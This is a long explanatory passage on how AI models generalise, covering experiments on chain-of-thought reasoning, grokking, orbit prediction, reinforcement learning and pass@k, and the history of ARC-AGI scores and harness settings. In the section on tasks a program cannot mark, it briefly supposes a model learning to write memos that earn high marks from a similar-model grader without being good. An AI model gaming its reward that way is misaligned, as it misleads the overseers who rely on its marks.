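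Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. They trained networks to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step, as language models do when they reason step by step.

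The networks were always right on the combinations they had been trained on. One network was trained on replacing twice, replacing then moving, and moving then replacing. When tested on moving twice, it gave the right answer 0.01% of the time. Its reasoning was correct every time, but its final answer didn't follow from it. Another network was trained on the operations in one order and tested on the reverse order. Its answers were always right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but the steps it wrote were always wrong. Both failures suggest that these networks were imitating the form of the reasoning in their training data. Networks trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or removing letters to make four.

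Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem, which with high probability limits the error on test cases to

training error + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how different the test cases are from the training cases, from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees good performance when Δ is small, but it doesn't show that performance must be bad when Δ is large. Because the error can't exceed B, the theorem's limit on error adds no information once Δ reaches 0.5. The case for brittleness therefore depends on the experiments.

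In these experiments, training on three combinations of two operations did not teach the network that operations can be combined in any way. That isn't very surprising, since nothing in the training data required it. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding examples of new combinations, amounting to about 0.015% of the data, was enough for the network to generalise quickly. But this fix requires the developer to know which new combinations will come up.

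*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that whether a network generalises can depend on how it has to combine facts. The networks learned invented facts and had to draw conclusions from them without writing out any steps. Some questions required composition, which means chaining facts together, such as working out the home town of Ann's boss from the facts that her boss is Bob and Bob's home town is Leeds. Others required comparison, such as using Ann's and Bob's ages to decide who is older. When training continued long after the networks reached perfect training accuracy, they learned to do both with facts like those they had practised combining. They could also compare facts they had only learned individually, but they could not compose them.

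The likely reason is that a transformer processes a question through a fixed series of layers and mostly looks up single facts in the early ones. It can compare two people's ages by looking up both at once, but in a composition it must find Bob before it can look up his home town, and by then it may have passed the layers that store that fact. Transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer do better at composition. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that even these may not transfer their skill to new facts as hoped, and that a network can grok without acquiring a general circuit for reasoning.

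The clearest success used a different kind of training called meta-learning, in which a network practises learning itself. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network on a constantly changing series of tasks that each required combining parts. They report that it handled new combinations about as systematically as people do, which they present as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. When the tasks keep changing, storing old answers doesn't help much, so the network does better by working out each new task from its examples. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* similarly reports that meta-learning enabled a network to handle pairings of colours and animals missing from the examples in its prompt.

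These networks could learn a new task quickly only after practising many tasks from the same family. Their success is strong evidence that neural networks can generalise compositionally, but weaker evidence that they can pass Chollet's stricter test, which is to cope with situations that neither they nor their developers have encountered.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also learn a rule that generalises well but is not the one its developers hoped for. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

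F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law applies to much more than planets, so a network that had learned it should adapt easily to new problems in physics.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. In systems it had never seen, it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). After a little further training on the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

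To find out what law the predictions implied, they repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best fit the results. For five different samples it found five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three of them left out distance altogether. The method can work, since the software did recover Newton's law from a simpler model that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The network wasn't necessarily calculating any of the odd formulas, which may just be the best summary of bad predictions. But it clearly hadn't learned forces in a form it could easily use.

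Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently kept enough information to predict the next move and lost some of the rest.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to find out why the orbit network had failed. One problem was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The network therefore had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and measured how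 accurately they could read different quantities from its internal activity:

| Positions the network could see | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, and the force when it was given only two. The ellipse-fitting version also made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not favour the one that represented the force.

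This shows that a transformer can represent Newton's forces with some help. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more, which counts as built-in knowledge in Chollet's ratio. They found the forces by looking inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the network could use them in a new task, which is a harder test. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

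The orbit experiment also shows the limits of compression. At 3.6 bits per weight, the original network could store about 0.02 bits for each of its 20 billion training tokens, so it had to find a pattern, but something like Kepler's ellipses would have been enough. The force law might have been more useful with more varied data, such as falling apples and rockets. Vafa and colleagues tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and got no better results, but those pairs still follow simple orbits.

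### Whether large models learn rules in the same way

Nobody can yet repeat Nanda's analysis for a whole frontier model. The analysis took a lot of manual work even for a one-layer network doing one task, and a large model uses many more circuits for harder tasks. Researchers therefore have to look for signs of the same process in a model's behaviour, or in parts of the model.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) follows a language model through pre-training on ordinary text and finds that the ability to generalise some grammatical patterns appears only after a delay, along with changes in the model's internal representations. It also notes that an earlier study of grokking in large models tested them only after extra training on the test tasks, which might have caused any delay in that study. Ordinary text contains many varied examples of grammar, so this result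 doesn't show that models acquire rules for rarer kinds of problem.

To extend their negative result, Zhao and colleagues trained two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on their letter puzzles and found the same pattern of failures. However, both models are small by current standards, and narrow extra training might itself make a model less flexible. A model that failed whenever familiar steps came in a new order would also have great difficulty achieving Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the disguised planning problems. The near-zero scores on letter puzzles therefore don't describe how the best models perform in general, though these models may still fail in the same way where they had little relevant training data.

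Together with the small-network results, this evidence makes it look unlikely that neural networks are generally unable to learn rules. Whether a network learns a general rule or a collection of shortcuts seems to depend on which one its training makes more useful or easier to store. Developers can influence this by varying the data, penalising complexity and training on many tasks. This helps a company pursuing AGI in the economic sense, since it can keep adding tasks. It is less encouraging for AGI defined by efficient learning, because the small networks that generalised needed an enormous amount of training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives large models even more training, including in combining skills they already have.

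## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or makes old ones reliable

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but researchers disagree about what this training adds. It might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. In the second case, pre-training limits which problems the model can solve, and more reinforcement learning won't raise that limit.

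### What happens in a training step

Suppose a model gets a problem from a school maths contest and writes eight answers. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it a mark of 1 or 0. In a widely used method called GRPO, each answer then gets a score:

advantage = the answer's mark − the average mark of the eight

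If two of the eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.25, so the right answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The usual version also divides these scores by how much the marks vary. Training then makes the words of the right answers slightly more probable and those of the wrong answers slightly less, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The model must therefore find a solution by chance before training can reinforce it. A model that solves the problem once in 50 attempts will have at least one success in about 15% of its batches of eight. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one batch in 125,000 will contain a success. This is the main reason to think that reinforcement learning can only make skills from pre-training more reliable.

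But making familiar steps more reliable can also let a model solve new problems. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 100,000 attempts (0.1^5). If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 59% of the time (0.9^5) without having learned any new step. Reinforcement learning has also produced new strategies in games such as Go, where programs practised until they played better than any person.

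### Giving the models many attempts

One way to test whether training extends a model's range is to allow it many attempts at each problem. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

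| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 45 | 59.7% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 128 | 92.5% | 60% |

The trained model is thirty times as likely to succeed at the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it after about 45 attempts. In this example, training has made the model much more useful, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

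Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this in real models. They compared versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons for programming and for problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised a model's success at the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% on the practice problems, but reduced the share it could solve within 256 attempts.

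With so many attempts, a model might guess some answers correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The same crossings appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

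Yue and colleagues conclude that the training did not produce new kinds of reasoning. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. The trained model could solve a narrower range of problems partly because its answers were less varied, but making its word choices more random recovered only a little of the lost range.

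Distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce reasoning written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A distilled model with 7 billion weights beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Training on reasoning that it would rarely have produced itself evidently taught the small model to solve more problems.

These experiments used fairly small models and far less training than a leading company can afford. In the comparison of training methods, for example, the model trained on only 2,000 problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can solve.

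How much the crossings matter depends on the job. Someone searching for a computer-checked proof can run a thousand attempts and keep one that works, so a model with a wide range is valuable. An office agent that has to get fifty steps right usually can't try each step 128 times, so the trained model would suit that job much better. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning could still automate a lot of work.

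### Learning to combine functions

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new skills comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to perform 25 operations on strings of letters. Each operation had a meaningless name, such as "func_16", so that the model couldn't guess from the name what the operation did. One operation removes vowels, for instance, and another reverses the string. Applying both to "kiwis" gives "kws" and then "swk". If a third operation then doubles every letter, the result is "sswwkk".

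After the model had learned the operations one at a time, Yuan and colleagues gave it reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The program marked only the final answer. They then tested the model on combinations of operations it had not practised combining:

| Second stage of training | Two operations | Three operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | below 25% | near 0% |
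| Imitating correct answers to two-operation problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-operation problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations also raised accuracy on problems combining four operations from 1% to about 15%. The model trained by imitation, which learned to predict the text of its own correct solutions, did poorly, as did the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on letter puzzles. Those networks' failure to combine operations may therefore have come more from the training method than from a limit of neural networks in general.

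When Yuan and colleagues allowed about a thousand attempts per problem, the trained model's lead over the model from the first stage shrank on problems with one or two operations, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. But with five operations, the lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25. The mistakes also changed. Before the second stage, the model ignored part of the combination in more than half its answers to three-operation problems. After practising pairs, it never did this, and most of its remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single operation.

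Yuan and colleagues think earlier studies found no new skills because they used problems that the base models could already solve given enough attempts, which left little to learn. This explains why trained models would do no better than base models, but not why they would do worse. The two papers together may be better explained if reinforcement learning adds some abilities and removes others, with the balance depending on the practice problems.

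Some of the skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of the three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combined string operations, with no further practice at Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had practised the string combinations but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

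This is real transfer between rather different tasks, though a 35% success rate is not very impressive. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems. Going from two string operations to three is partly a matter of handling a longer problem, but the improvement at Countdown is harder to explain by length.

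### When there is nothing to reinforce

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports results that seem to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. The model had to solve chains of algebra problems, using each answer in the next problem. When its earlier training included worked chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When it had seen only single problems, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement.

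The difference may come from how hard the first practice problems were. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of operations, which their model could sometimes get right, whereas the algebra model practised on chains of at least three. If it never completed one, all its attempts scored zero and training had nothing to reinforce. If that explains the difference, developers could often avoid the problem by starting with easier combinations.

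Researchers can also give the model help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's range, adds a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This shows that training can extend a model's range, but some of the new reasoning came from the teacher. A company with the world's most capable model has no stronger model to copy, so it would need human experts or a way for the model to discover the reasoning itself.

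### Harder problems, combined methods and new methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separate three ways in which a maths problem can go beyond what a model has practised:

| What the test requires | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The same method on a harder case | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided figure |
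| A combination of known methods | Find common factors of whole numbers, and separately find roots of polynomials | Find the highest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| A new method | Solve polynomial equations by listing possible fractions and testing them | Solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 |

For the combination, you factorise both polynomials and find that they share x² + 1. In the equation that needs a new method, the only whole numbers or fractions that could work are 1, 2 and 4 and their negatives, and none does. But if you substitute x = t − 2/t, most of the terms cancel and leave

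t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

This is a quadratic in t⁵, and one solution, t⁵ = 8, gives x ≈ 0.196. Nothing in the practice problems suggests the substitution.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 problems for each type of test. The model often improved on harder versions of the problems it had practised, but the gains varied widely. On logic puzzles, where it began at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. On the hardest common-factor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even after practice on all four easier levels. *ProRL* suggests that reinforcement learning helps most where the base model starts out weak, but Sun and colleagues found no such consistent pattern.

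The gains on combined problems were much smaller. The model improved by nearly 70 points on one of the separate skills, but gained only a few points or nothing on most combinations. On problems that needed a new method, it usually stayed near zero. The one apparent success, a gain of 10 points, came from easier cases where the old method still worked. On one type of matrix problem, training lowered the model's accuracy on unconventional cases from 70% to 40% while improving it on conventional ones.

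Yuan and colleagues plausibly attribute the poor results on combinations to the training, in which Sun and colleagues taught the skills separately and never rewarded the model for combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this, finding that practice on separate skills may not be enough for the combinations, whereas practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. It therefore recommends training agents on whole sequences of actions, such as looking something up in a database and using the result to update a calendar.

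That suits a company that knows which combinations its customers need, but it doesn't help with new methods, since a developer who could write practice problems for a method would already know it. However, these results are from 2025 and come from a small model, so they don't show whether much larger models can find new methods. Companies have since published what they say are proofs of open problems by such models.

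### Two programming students

In November 2025, Patel interviewed the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the start-up Safe Superintelligence (*Ilya Sutskever*). Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. His explanation was that developers choose practice tasks with the tests in mind, and that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

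Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every standard technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

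The comparison is a good reason not to infer too much from a high score, because the more practice the score took, the less well it predicts how someone will do at other work. Heavy practice doesn't show that a student lacks talent, since a talented student could also practise for 10,000 hours. To compare their talent, you would have to see how both students learned something new.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. He suggested that pre-training is like 10,000 hours of practice that the model gets without separate training, because the relevant material is already somewhere in its data. If so, a fair comparison should also count what the student had learned before taking up competitive programming, just as LeCun's critics counted the teenager's 17 years before the driving lessons. Sutskever replied that a 15-year-old has received only a tiny fraction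 as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make.

Sutskever also considered whether evolution gives people a head start. He thought it probably does for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He inferred that people have a better way of learning. This is a reasonable argument, though evolution might have provided general abilities, such as language and planning, that also help with programming. Sutskever said he had ideas about what the better method might be but would not discuss them.

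One part of it may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a single score, and training then applies that score to every step. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, but thought developers could get the same results more slowly without them. He regarded poor generalisation as the deeper problem.

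The string experiment is some evidence against the strongest version of his view, since practice at one task improved performance at another. It is also evidence for a weaker version, because the model needed tens of thousands of generated problems to learn what most people would understand from an example or two.

### Tasks that a program can't mark

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) claims that recent gains in AI capability come mostly from reinforcement learning and are concentrated in mathematics, programming and formal proof, where answers can be checked easily and reliably. Most office work has no set of correct answers to check against, and a program can't reliably tell whether a legal memo is persuasive or a research plan is worth following. The paper argues that when the only feedback comes from human preferences or another language model, reasoning becomes fluent but not dependable.

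It also gives a formula for what an unreliable marker costs. Suppose you generate N answers and keep the one with the highest mark. If the marks have a correlation of ρ with the answers' true quality, then matching what a perfect marker would get from N answers takes roughly

N^(1/ρ²)

answers. With a correlation of 0.7, you would need about 12,000 answers to do as well as a perfect marker does with 100. With a correlation of 0.5, you would need 100 million. The formula concerns choosing among answers, not training on them, and the paper's experiments are deliberately small. But it shows why pass@k can be misleading outside mathematics and code. One good memo among a thousand is of little use if nobody can pick it out cheaply.

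Skills learned on checkable tasks might still carry over to other work. Yuan and colleagues point to *Logic-RL*, a 2025 study in which training on logic puzzles improved performance at mathematics, and suggest that such transfer works when pre-training has already supplied the basic skills for the new task. Pre-training covers a lot of law and business, so if they are right, practice at combining steps in mathematics could also help a model write a memo. However, mathematics and Countdown both have answers that a program can check, so neither result directly tests transfer to work that a program can't check. A better test would be to train a model only on mathematics and code, then have lawyers compare memos it wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

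In Epoch's tests, models did better at coding than at open-ended work, as one would expect if skills from checkable tasks carry over only partly. But open-ended tasks may also be harder in themselves, and companies now train models directly on professional work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transfer.

If transfer is weak, developers will have to find other ways to mark open-ended work. They can pay experts, but reinforcement learning needs far more marks than experts can supply. They can also have language models do the marking. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and to exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. For instance, a model might learn to write memos that get high marks without being good, and a marker built from a similar model may well miss the same errors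 that the model makes.

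## The ARC-AGI puzzles, how the scores rose and what they show

A program can mark an ARC-AGI puzzle instantly, but Chollet designed the puzzles so that practice would help as little as possible. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must find from a few examples, and knowing facts about the world doesn't help. For about five years the puzzles were the best-known evidence that language models lacked an ability most people have. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the third version.

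### The grid puzzles

Versions 1 (2019) and 2 (March 2025) use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the second, with every cell correct.

In one public puzzle, the first grids show winding green lines on a black background. In the second grids, the black cells that green completely encloses have turned yellow. The other black cells stay black, including many that are next to green ones. To solve the new grid, you fill each closed loop with yellow and leave any loop with a gap unchanged.

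Solving the puzzles takes only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects and of inside and outside. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a version 1 puzzle and 300 on a version 2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The rules in version 2 have more steps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that each step can depend on the result of the one before, so guessing the outcome without carrying them all out is practically impossible. When ARC Prize (2025) launched version 2, language models without extended reasoning scored 0%, while each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

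### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win.

The game tu93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover this by trying things. In one test, ARC Prize let Astra write its own software while playing, and its files show what it learned. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

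The designers tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the easy first one. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are harder and share few mechanics with them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55.

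A player's score depends on how few actions it takes. For each level,

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is roughly the median for people who finished that level. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, but the text puts the maximum at 115%.) An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with n levels is

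E = min(sum of l, sum of l × S) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where l is the number of a level and both sums cover only the levels completed. The first sum stops an AI from using very efficient play on early levels to make up for later ones it never finished. The total is the average over all games.

Suppose people need 10 actions for each level of a five-level game. An AI finishes level 1 in 10 actions, level 2 in 20 and level 3 in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and about 6%, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. An AI that finished every level but took twice as many actions as people would score 25%.

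ARC Prize (2026) announced the games by saying "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These numbers measure different things. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, while the AI figure is a squared measure of efficiency. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is plausible because a game could qualify even if eight of its ten testers did not finish it.

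### How the scores rose

The scores up to 2024 are now history, because they belong to methods and models that others have long since overtaken.

| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | 1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | Best competition entry with test-time training | 1 | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 1 | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | o3 | 2 | 3.0% |
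| 2025 | NVARC, winner of that year's competition | 2 | 24% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (Standard harness) | 3 | 62.7% |

AI systems took about five years to reach high scores on version 1. Scores on version 2 rose from 3.0% to over 90% in 14 months, and scores on version 3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six. The first published scores for version 3, the best of which was 0.37%, differed slightly because the scoring rule was later revised. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which compared the AI with the second-best of ten people. The revision made the human standard easier to reach, but every model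 still scored below 1% at that point.

Progress on version 3 was also sudden. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% in May 2026. Two months later, its successor scored 7.8%, about 18 times as much. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that result "scandalously bad and scandalously good" and guessed from the trend that models would saturate the test by the end of the year.

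### Program search and test-time training

The winning system in 2020 searched for programs by brute force. It had a library of hand-written operations, such as turning a grid or changing a colour, and tried combinations until one reproduced all the examples. The number of combinations grows very fast with the length of the sequence. With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible sequences of four.

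A language model can suggest more promising programs. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, described how he used one this way in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. About 5,000 times per puzzle, GPT-4o worked out a possible rule and wrote it as a Python program. Greenblatt's software ran every program on the examples, showed GPT-4o how the outputs of the best failed programs differed from the correct grids, and asked for about 3,000 revisions. It then chose the final answer by a vote among the programs that fitted the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles, whereas GPT-4o solved fewer than a tenth when answering directly.

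Chollet had been calling for something like this, telling Patel that the way forward was to combine neural networks, which are good at guessing, with an exact search over programs. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, later published a post called *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. But making 8,000 attempts at a puzzle is hardly efficient learning. Greenblatt's method relied on the examples to make it easy to pick out the right program, much as a proof checker makes it worthwhile to run a model a thousand times.

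Test-time training briefly updates a model's weights on the puzzle it is about to solve. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) set out the steps in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training*. If a puzzle has three example pairs, you can hide each one in turn and train the model to predict it from the other two, which gives three practice problems. Rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids gives many more. The model trains on these, answers the real question, and then returns to its original weights. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public puzzles this way, and 61.9% when combined with a program-writing system.

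Chollet had also recommended training on each new puzzle. In the Patel interview he said that a model with frozen weights could only retrieve what it had stored, and he praised a competitor, Jack Cole, for using this method. He had therefore asked for two of the methods that worked in 2024, and both went beyond the ordinary use of a language model.

### Long reasoning, refinement and tiny networks

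OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, worked differently. In its long passages of reasoning, it could propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another if it failed. In December 2024, a preview version scored 75.7% on version 1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet had not proposed training a language model to do this in ordinary words, but he called the result a breakthrough and suggested that o3 was in effect searching for programs written in natural language.

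Other developers put the same cycle of guessing and correcting outside the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats this "refinement loop" as the theme of that year's competition. A system proposes a solution, software checks it against the examples, and the system uses the errors to improve its next attempt. Greenblatt's revisions were an early version of this loop. Late in 2025 the start-up Poetiq built one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and scored 54% on version 2, at about $30 a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on its own, at $2.20 a puzzle.

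Refinement doesn't need a language model. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described a network with only 7 million weights, which improves its answer by running the same small calculation again and again. If x is the puzzle, y the current answer and z a scratchpad of numbers, each round repeats the first of these updates several times and then does the second once:

z ← f(x, y, z)

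y ← f(y, z)

After up to 16 passes, the network gives its final answer. It solved about 45% of version 1 and 8% of version 2 without pre-training on text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got almost the same score on version 1 by training a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. He trained it on the puzzles in the training set and the example pairs of the test puzzles, but not on the test answers.

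These small networks learned from about a thousand puzzles, so they are much more sample-efficient than a language model trained on most of the internet. But Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The networks had to combine familiar concepts in new ways, and the much lower scores on version 2 suggest that they could not combine very many.

### The settings that held GPT-5.6 Sol back

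In version 3, a harness (the software around the model) passes the model each frame, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize wanted a plain harness so that the score would reflect the model and not the engineers' ingenuity. The harness can greatly affect the score. When researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

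OpenAI's engineers were puzzled when Sol, which had proved an open conjecture in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allowed only about 40 frames.

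OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, had the model summarise them ("compaction"). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the higher score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the harder private games.

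Chollet accepted much of the complaint. The Decoder reported that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings available to every customer fair, as long as testers reported them and their cost. ARC Prize then tested Astra in two setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter uses the model company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations.

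| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did nearly as well with no reasoning effort as with the maximum. With no reasoning effort, there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's gain may come from a good summary of the game so far. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers.

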